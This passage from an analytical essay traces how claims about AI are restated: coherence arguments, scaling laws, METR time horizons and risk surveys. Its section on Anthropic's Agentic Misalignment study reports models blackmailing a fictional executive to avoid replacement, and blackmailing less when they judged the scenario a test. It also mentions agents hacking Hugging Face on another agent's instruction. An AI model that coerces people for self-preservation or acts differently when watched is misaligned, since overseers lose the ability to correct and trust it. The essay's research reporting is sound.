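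Grace made a different objection, that Shah's argument is about logical implication when what matters is probability. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything out. Grace also argued that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one that costs $7 and adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the bot wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and is weighing these inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it just likes agreeing to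 things. Its designers also have a reason to change it, and a more coherent competitor might replace it.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. This seems plausible, but Grace's title is firmer than the text, where she calls the step from coherence to goals "my guess". She also points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure may be weak, and that the arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts, the research project that published the post, also has a reference page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* (2021), with the heading "Coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness".

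Grace lists Richard Ngo among those who agree with Shah. Ngo had also considered whether restricting utility functions to states of the world would rescue the original argument.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenged an earlier step in the argument. Coherence arguments need a theorem showing that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky presents in his essay as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that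 preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness condition most. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If you still can't choose with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

If your preferences have gaps, you might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar for nothing. But your preferences don't force you to make both swaps, and you could avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences, without ever requiring it to act against its preferences.

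The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had published a book of money-pump arguments the year before, objected in the comments. By the time you choose between the album and the egg, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so Gustafsson thinks you have no reason to let it influence you. Thornley replied that Gustafsson was discussing what is rational, whereas the coherence argument is about what advanced AI systems will do, and these might adopt the rule because it protects them. The reply seems enough to show that an agent can avoid this trap without complete preferences, but it doesn't show that real systems will follow the rule.

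Other commenters objected to the title because the theorems on Thornley's list are real theorems and relate to coherence. One compared the post to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter, since no theorem has the content the argument needs. That defends the post well but not its title, which omits the definition that makes it true. Another commenter wondered who would be in a position to money-pump a superintelligence.

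*Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (Bales, 2023) treats the same argument more cautiously. It presents the argument as claiming that sophisticated systems are "unlikely to be exploitable", because exploitability "plausibly interferes" with acting competently. It concludes that the argument fails, but that understanding why can help people model advanced AI.

### Training as the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that Shah had missed how the argument works. He argued that training grades AI systems on later results, so strategies that go round in circles get poor grades, and any preference for one exact history would soon disappear. As an example of the result, he offered the hacking of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site in July 2026 after another AI agent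 gave it to them.

Another commenter replied that the case for danger has two parts: an AI will care about outcomes, and a competent AI that cares about outcomes will pursue dangerous instrumental goals. Yudkowsky's point about training supports the first part, which no coherence theorem can establish. Shah had already said in 2018 that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot, but that this was a fact about people and not a consequence of the mathematics.

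Some of the remaining disagreement was about whether the phrase "coherence arguments" includes claims about training. But one commenter also offered a counterexample, a pretend stock market in a classroom where the pupils care only about making prices match their favourite silly numbers. Anyone could profit from the mispricing, but nobody would try. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of pretend money and more coherent traders would dominate the market, but this works only if some of the traders want to make money.

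The premise about training is plausible, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence that some AI agents can pursue an outcome effectively. But the premise has its own conditions. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in a setting unlike the one it trained in. Levine's version of the coherence argument claims only that competition "may" select for agents that behave like maximisers.

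The table compares short versions with what their authors' arguments support.

| Year | Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Yudkowsky, conclusion | "by default and barring special cases" | None |
| Undated | Arbital | "ceteris paribus" | None |
| 2018 | Shah, section heading | "All behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" | Conditions (utility over whole histories) |
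| 2021 | Grace, title | "imply a force for goal-directed behavior" | Modal strength (a guess in the text) |
| 2021 | AI Impacts | "doesn't logically require goal-directedness" | None |
| 2023 | Thornley, title | "There are no coherence theorems" | Conditions (Thornley's definition) |
| 2023 | Bales | "unlikely to be exploitable" | None |
| 2024 | *What do coherence arguments actually prove*, on Yudkowsky's view | "any (or virtually any) sufficiently advanced AI" | Modal strength, conditions |
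| 2026 | Levine | "competition may therefore select" | None |

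## What did the scaling hypothesis claim, and how was it restated?

The scaling hypothesis was the claim that making fairly simple neural networks larger, and increasing their data and computing power to match, would be enough to produce general intelligence. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that change during training. Slogans such as "scale is all you need" left out most of what supporters had said about data, training methods and their own uncertainty.

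People often confuse the scaling hypothesis with scaling laws and the "bitter lesson". A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements of how a model's prediction error changes with its size, data or computing power, and it covers only the range that researchers tested. The bitter lesson is practical advice to AI researchers to favour general methods that can use more and more computing power. Someone could accept both and still reject the hypothesis, for example because they think general intelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

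### What the curve measures

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and learned from between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The researchers also found that changing the networks' shape, for example by making them deeper and narrower, hardly affected performance.

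They measured prediction error as "loss", which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. As any one resource grew, the loss fell along a power law, provided that the other resources weren't holding the model back. For C, the total computation in training, the law is:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

The corresponding exponents were −0.076 for the number of parameters and −0.095 for the number of tokens.

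These exponents are so small that ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. A model with a loss of 3 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 5%. That would rise to about 7% with ten times the computing power, and to about 22% with a million times.

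The formula also assumes enough data, the best model size for the budget, and small enough batches of text at each training step. In an appendix headed "Caveats", Kaplan and colleagues first wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. They added that their curves fitted the smallest datasets poorly, and that they might have failed to tune some important setting.

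They knew that the trends had to end somewhere. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can perfectly predict what people will write next. Two of their curves also contradicted each other. Their recipe for efficient training added data very slowly as the budget grew, and with so little data the loss could fall only as C^(−0.03), not C^(−0.05). At some point the computing curve would therefore predict a lower loss than the data curve allowed. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down there or earlier. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.)

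Kaplan and colleagues described this point as "many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was already within a factor of three of the estimate. GPT-3's loss still followed the earlier trend.

Some recent summaries still mention that the gains are small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) says that the work that made improvement predictable "also formalized diminishing returns".

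### Why lower error doesn't reveal which skills appear

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and an important skill may affect very little of that text. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing at random, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone looking only at the loss could not tell whether an improvement of that size came from learning pronouns or rare spellings.

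Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on useful tasks. They also thought that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability, much as figures for economic growth don't show which inventions are behind it.

Percentages can also make progress look too small. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, the rough value Kaplan and colleagues gave for the point where their curves cross. A model that improves from 2.0 to 1.8 cuts its loss by only 10%, but it removes two-thirds of the removable error. So we can't read "11%" as "11% more intelligent", or as a sign that the extra computing power was wasted.

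### Strong and weak versions

Gwern defined two versions of the scaling hypothesis in a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3. In the strong version, once researchers find an architecture that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train bigger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". This behavior emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on "all the tasks & data", so the claim depends on the tasks and data as well as on the network's size.

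In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to the AI company DeepMind, general intelligence will require researchers to "find the right algorithms" for one part of the mind after another, although they can then make each part larger.

The essay favours the strong version, which Gwern had once doubted and now found "more and more plausible". It also considers whether training might have needed more text than exists, or an entirely different architecture. Gwern thought GPT-3 had largely answered these worries, but was much less sure what would come next. If the curve continued for another thousandfold increase in computing power, a future model's loss would be nearly 30% below GPT-3's. Gwern did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of no one who did.

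Later writers have used the same labels, "weak" and "strong", for different claims. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) defines the weak version as the claim that error falls as a power law, and the strong version as the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. *The scaling hypothesis*, a personal web page by iohanngrig, defines the weak version as the claim that models will keep improving with scale but will need changes to their architecture or objective to reach general intelligence.

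A reader who doesn't notice the difference could take good evidence for one weak hypothesis as support for another. Experiments like those of Kaplan and colleagues bear directly on Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak version, but they provide almost no evidence about whether DeepMind was right to build a mind piece by piece. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also argue that no observation could refute their strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. That is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as a scientific prediction, and Gwern had admitted to the same gap.

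### A correction to the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers who get more computing power should use most of it to make their models larger. They summed this up as "Big models may be more important than big data". With ten times the computing power, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much data.

Developers soon acted as if the claim had no "may" in it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

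Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a developer should increase each by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result partly to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step and usually shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. When they measured the loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so the model did worse than it would have in a run meant to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

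Kaplan and colleagues had come close to identifying this problem in one of their original caveats, which said they had not tried higher learning rates in short runs. But they had also tested several schedules on a small model and concluded that the choice of schedule was "mostly irrelevant".

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing power as training Gopher, a model four times the size. On a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

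The correction also changes where the old trends should break down. If data grows as C^(0.5), the loss could fall roughly as C^(−0.048) under the original data curve, almost as fast as the computing curve predicts. This calculation is rough because it mixes results from two papers, but it suggests that the contradiction came mostly from the recipe rather than from an approaching limit on language models.

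The new recipe also had caveats. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and saw signs that they might still be overestimating the best model size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and challenged their reported confidence intervals, one of which was only 0.001 wide. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also meant only to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users might prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it would cost less to run.

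### The bitter lesson

The practical advice comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), from 70 years of AI research, that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective". In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later.

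The word "ultimately" limits Sutton's claim to the long run. He wrote that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", and expected general methods to win because computing keeps getting cheaper. A team that needs a working product by next spring could accept his whole argument and still rely on expert knowledge. CodeSOTA's *The Bitter Lesson* (2025) introduces the essay with the unqualified claim that general methods beat human-engineered approaches "Every time". Even an exact quotation of the famous sentence is incomplete because, as Cook (2025) pointed out in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, you have to read further to learn what the general methods are more effective than.

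The essay also argues for search and learning, not for language models in particular. It ends by calling for agents that "can discover like we can" instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. A model that learns from human writing fits the first description rather badly. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, a post from late 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of scaling, reported that Sutton had recently expressed serious concerns about the field's current approach.

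Marcus had earlier changed Sutton's lesson in another way. His May 2022 post, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, summarized it as the claim that only "more data, computed over more effectively" has led to advances in AI. But Sutton's chess example depended on search, with hardly any learning from data.

### "The Game is Over!"

Marcus wrote the 2022 post in reply to Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who had announced on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" This sounded unconditional in his own words, but de Freitas went straight on to say that developers still had to make models bigger, safer and more efficient, and give them "smarter memory, more modalities, INNOVATIVE DATA". Some of these are research problems that a bigger computer wouldn't solve by itself.

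Marcus quoted the list in de Freitas's tweet in full. He called the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. Later that year, Marcus described de Freitas as arguing that AI just needs "more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers". In a 2025 Fortune article, Marcus replaced the rest of the list after "compute efficient" with "[etc]", omitting de Freitas's mention of memory and new kinds of data.

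The same article gives "scale is all you need" as the movement's motto, which is still sold on T-shirts. It describes the hypothesis as the idea that general intelligence would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models). This description is closer to the motto than to Gwern's version, which also requires a suitable architecture and varied tasks. Mind Matters' *Flash!: Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds* goes further and leaves out training, which makes the idea very easy to ridicule. It says that scaling "just means making computers bigger and faster" in the hope that intelligence will follow.

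### What companies told the public and investors

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 blog post that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", but he didn't say what had got better. Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, a set of notes on the post, took this to highlight that scaling laws can predict when language models will reach some definition of general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues' curves predict loss, and there is no agreed way to convert loss into general intelligence.

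Altman made a more specific claim in *Three Observations* in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He added that it "appears" developers can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains.

Altman kept the most important caveat about resources by using a logarithm, which means that each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources used. He also qualified his claims with "roughly" and "It appears". But he replaced prediction error with intelligence, and his phrase "arbitrary amounts" sets no upper limit, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had said that their trends must level off. He added that the laws hold over many orders of magnitude. In the 2020 experiments, the law for computing power held over eight, but for data Kaplan and colleagues claimed only "over two".

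Within days, John Clark (2025) concluded in *OpenAI CEO*, a mailing-list discussion, that a small increase in computing power leads to a big increase in intelligence, the opposite of what a logarithm implies. After another member objected, Clark apologized and posted what he called the actual quote. It had the logarithm right, but it was still a paraphrase, in which companies "can spend virtually unlimited amounts of money". It also omitted the original's "Roughly" and "It appears".

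The news article *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* explains the cost better, stating that steady gains require exponentially more resources. But it also describes scaling laws as linking a model's size "with its capabilities", when the original curves link size with loss. The article says these rules of thumb inform much of the industry's rush to buy chips, build data centres and reopen nuclear plants.

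Companies can also act on a belief in scale without making a checkable claim. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's filing for investors, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of that computing power will presumably serve paying customers, so the figure does not show how much Anthropic is betting on larger training runs. Mowshowitz summarizes the core of the business plan as having AI help build better AI, which involves much more than making the same network bigger.

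Marcus wrote in late 2025 that belief in scaling had shaped "even government policy". He may well be right, but he gave no evidence about which version of the claim officials had heard.

### "Scaling has hit a wall"

Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and similar claims became popular in 2024 and 2025. "Scaling has hit a wall" could mean that larger models trained on more text are improving more slowly. It could also mean that every use of extra computing power has stopped helping, or that scaling will never produce general intelligence. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the other two.

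The original curve also predicts slow improvement. If a developer spends ten times as much and the loss falls by 11%, users may be disappointed, but the scaling law has held. Evidence against the law would be a loss higher than the curve predicted.

The best-known evidence at the time was of a different kind. Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, pointed to GPT-5, which was "supposed to be a game-changer". This was a good reply to people who had promised that GPT-5 would be close to general intelligence. In the post from late 2025, he also cited a study in which 95% of companies were getting little return from generative AI. That could equally be because the models had stopped improving or because companies hadn't yet learned to use them.

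That post also overstates Marcus's own earlier position. Of scaling as a route to general intelligence, he wrote, "I said it would never work. It didn't". In the May 2022 post, he wrote only that scaling "hasn't worked yet" and that "It may just be" that the best path lies elsewhere. The later post also reprints a passage from the earlier one that begins "[Scaling] may well be better than anything else we currently have". The original passage began with "It", and the sentence before it was about Gato, a single DeepMind system.

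### Which conditions have later results removed?

Writers no longer need to limit the trend to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, because GPT-3 extended it to larger models in 2020. Two years later, Chinchilla showed that training a smaller model on more data could get better results from the same computing power. Writers still need to say that the trend describes loss and that it must eventually flatten.

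Anyone making a claim about scaling also needs to specify which kind they mean. The 2020 curves cover training on text. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers or finished tasks, and let them do more computation before they answer. Altman's 2025 formula counted the resources for both training and running a model. According to iohanngrig, the hypothesis should now be about "effectively-used compute, not raw compute", because how well developers use computing power changed so much between 2022 and 2026. A slowdown in one kind of scaling is therefore weak evidence about the others.

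Supporters and critics can disagree about whether this supports the original hypothesis. In a 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start a race towards giant models that handle text, images and video. These models would form the core of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, such as coding. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." Gwern imagined reinforcement learning as part of this, so its success doesn't refute that version of the hypothesis. It does count against the slogan on the T-shirt, because researchers had to change how models learn as well as make them bigger.

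Another condition is no longer needed because of what AI can now do. In 2020, a careful writer had to say that larger models *might* become capable of difficult intellectual work. In November 2026, about a year after Marcus declared the slogan dead, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The measured length of tasks AI can finish has also increased. It is no longer reasonable to say that AI progress has hit a wall.

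But these results don't show that scale was enough, because size, data, training methods and tools all changed together. To test whether scale is enough, researchers would have to enlarge a model without improving anything else, and developers have had little reason to hold back their other improvements. So a writer can now say without a caveat that AI does work that once seemed out of reach, but should still present the claim that scale alone will produce general intelligence as a conjecture.

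The table compares short versions with the claims they restate.

| Year | Source | Claim restated | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | De Freitas | Scaling hypothesis | "It's all about scale now!" | Evidential status; conditions (he listed some afterwards) |
| 2022 | Marcus | De Freitas's view | "more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers" | Conditions |
| 2024 | Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, weak version | Scaling hypothesis | "error rates decrease" | Subject (error, not general intelligence) |
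| 2025 | *Three Observations* | Scaling law | "arbitrary amounts of money" | Subject, conditions |
| 2025 | John Clark, corrected version | Altman's formula | "virtually unlimited amounts of money" | Modal strength |
| 2025 | Fortune | Scaling hypothesis | "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" | Conditions |
| 2025 | CodeSOTA | Bitter lesson | "Every time" | Quantity, conditions |
| 2025 | Marcus | His own 2022 criticism | "I said it would never work" | Modal strength |
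| Undated | Mind Matters | Scaling hypothesis | "making computers bigger and faster" | Subject, conditions |
| 2026 | *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* | Scaling law | "also formalized diminishing returns" | None |

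## Do experiments, benchmarks and surveys lose their conditions in the same way?

Experiments, benchmarks and surveys mostly lose their conditions in the same way. People who restate a measurement often leave out what was measured, or on whom, much as people who restate Bostrom leave out "in principle". Measurements also go out of date much faster than philosophical arguments do, so a writer can quote a 2025 test with all its conditions and still mislead readers about the AI they are using now.

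### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

The researchers used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The researchers timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they attempted most of the tasks, and estimated times for 21 others. Each model tried each task about eight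 times, and a computer scored the results.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes for 50% success. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. Assuming a factor of five, a model with o3's horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and about a third of the time on four-hour tasks. So it would be wrong to say that o3 could do every task under 110 minutes, or that it could do nothing longer.

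A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its measurements and answers to common questions, gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

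The main finding was that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happened to be easy would raise every model's horizon together.

METR also stated several limits. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours. METR's forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years began with "If these results generalize".

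An earlier version of the paper was titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A later version added the word "Software", so here the paper's most widely read line gained a condition.

### Hours of difficulty, not hours of unattended work

The most common misreading is that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work by itself for 12 hours. METR answers "No" to this question on its Q&A page. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent might also run for days without doing any task that METR would count as long. For example, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

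In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors put this misreading first in a list of limitations published by METR (2026). The author also wrote that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, and only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The author asked readers to take the error bars seriously, too. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20.

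Journalists have both repeated the misreadings and reported on them. Thompson, who wrote a guide to myths about the chart, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph".

Restatements vary a lot in quality. In May 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* introduced Kwa and colleagues' results under a heading about tasks that agents can "reliably complete", which is an odd description of a 50% success rate. The text under that heading explains the threshold properly, and Kwa and colleagues had themselves written "50% reliability" in a caption.

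Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said in February that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months or so. The quantity that doubled was the length of software tasks, and nobody knows how to convert that into a measure of how good AI is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a tenfold increase in task length from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

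A month later, Cotra (2026) kept the main conditions in an ordinary sentence when she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed "around half the time" at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Working at METR presumably helped her keep them. She gave the newer Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and said she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

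### METR's corrections and the 2026 update

METR has revised its numbers in public. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks and disclosed that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In March it explained that it had just fixed a statistical mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the horizons of recent models (METR, 2026). The fix lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

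These problems matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

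That partly answers Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its staff's peers. The objection is a good reason to distrust a statement like "this model has a 12-hour horizon", but a weaker reason to doubt that horizons have been growing exponentially.

In a larger update that METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming more difficult to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

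Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate and the kind of work. Most of METR's original tasks were self-contained, while an employee's week also includes meetings and draws on half-remembered conversations and knowledge of the company. But the headline does include one large qualification, that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test".

That qualification may itself be too strong. Faisal's summary says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but adds that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, whereas the best models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both articles also say that the original chart showed task length doubling every four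 months, but the 2025 paper said seven months, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

Critics have dropped METR's conditions too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against applying benchmark horizons to everyday research. But Naam also writes that METR's horizon "measures benchmark performance", and it could measure that correctly even if it is a poor guide to other work. The title's criticism applies more to people who ignored that condition than to the chart.

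### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read that the company planned to replace it and came across compromising information about the person responsible. The researchers counted how often each model tried blackmail.

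In the main version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates come from repeated runs of one scenario, so they don't measure how often a model would resort to blackmail across the situations it encounters in deployment, where the rate could be much lower.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. They had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they wrote that putting so many important facts close together may have prompted the models to use them. They had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The scenario might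 therefore have understated the danger in some ways and exaggerated it in others.

The headlines had started a month earlier, when Anthropic described a similar test in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. On 22 May 2025 TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The engineer was a character in the emails, and no real engineer had tried to take the model offline. The present tense also made an experimental result sound like regular behaviour. The BBC's headline the next day, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", was more accurate, since the model had only been told this.

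After the June study, TechCrunch wrote that, according to Anthropic, most AI models "will resort to blackmail". In the same article, it explained the set-up and reported that Anthropic considered such behaviour uncommon in current models. Fortune used "up to 96%" in its headline, which is accurate but presents the worst result as a summary of all 16 models.

Lynch and colleagues claimed that models trained to be harmless could still behave this way. One convincing case is enough to show that this is possible, and a contrived case can be convincing. Some sceptics dismissed the study because Lynch and colleagues had designed the scenario to produce bad behaviour, but that is an objection to the headlines, not to the study's claim. As with the orthogonality thesis, showing that the behaviour is likely requires different evidence.

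### Which researchers, and what did the surveys ask?

Surveys can also lose a condition because readers rarely see the question. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* is a philosophy paper arguing that safety measures could make an eventual AI disaster worse. Citing Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, it reports that 36% of "AI researchers" in a survey agreed or weakly agreed that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a full nuclear war in the next century.

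The AI Index took the figure from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues. NLP (natural language processing) is the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its main results come from 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's leading venues in the previous few years, about 5% of those who qualified.

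Michael and colleagues asked whether it was "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century" that was "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably agree. So the 36% figure is the share of respondents who found such a catastrophe plausible, and doesn't measure how likely they thought it was.

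Cappelen and colleagues kept the most important qualifiers, "agree or weakly agree" and "could". But they described the respondents as AI researchers in general rather than language researchers, and changed "this century" to "the next century". Neither change affects their argument, which assumes that AI is an existential threat and mentions the survey in a footnote. However, a reader who copied the footnote would misreport who was surveyed and what period the question covered.

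A more famous figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which asked researchers for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (17%). Random subsets of them saw different questions, and only 162 people answered this one, fewer than 4% of those contacted.

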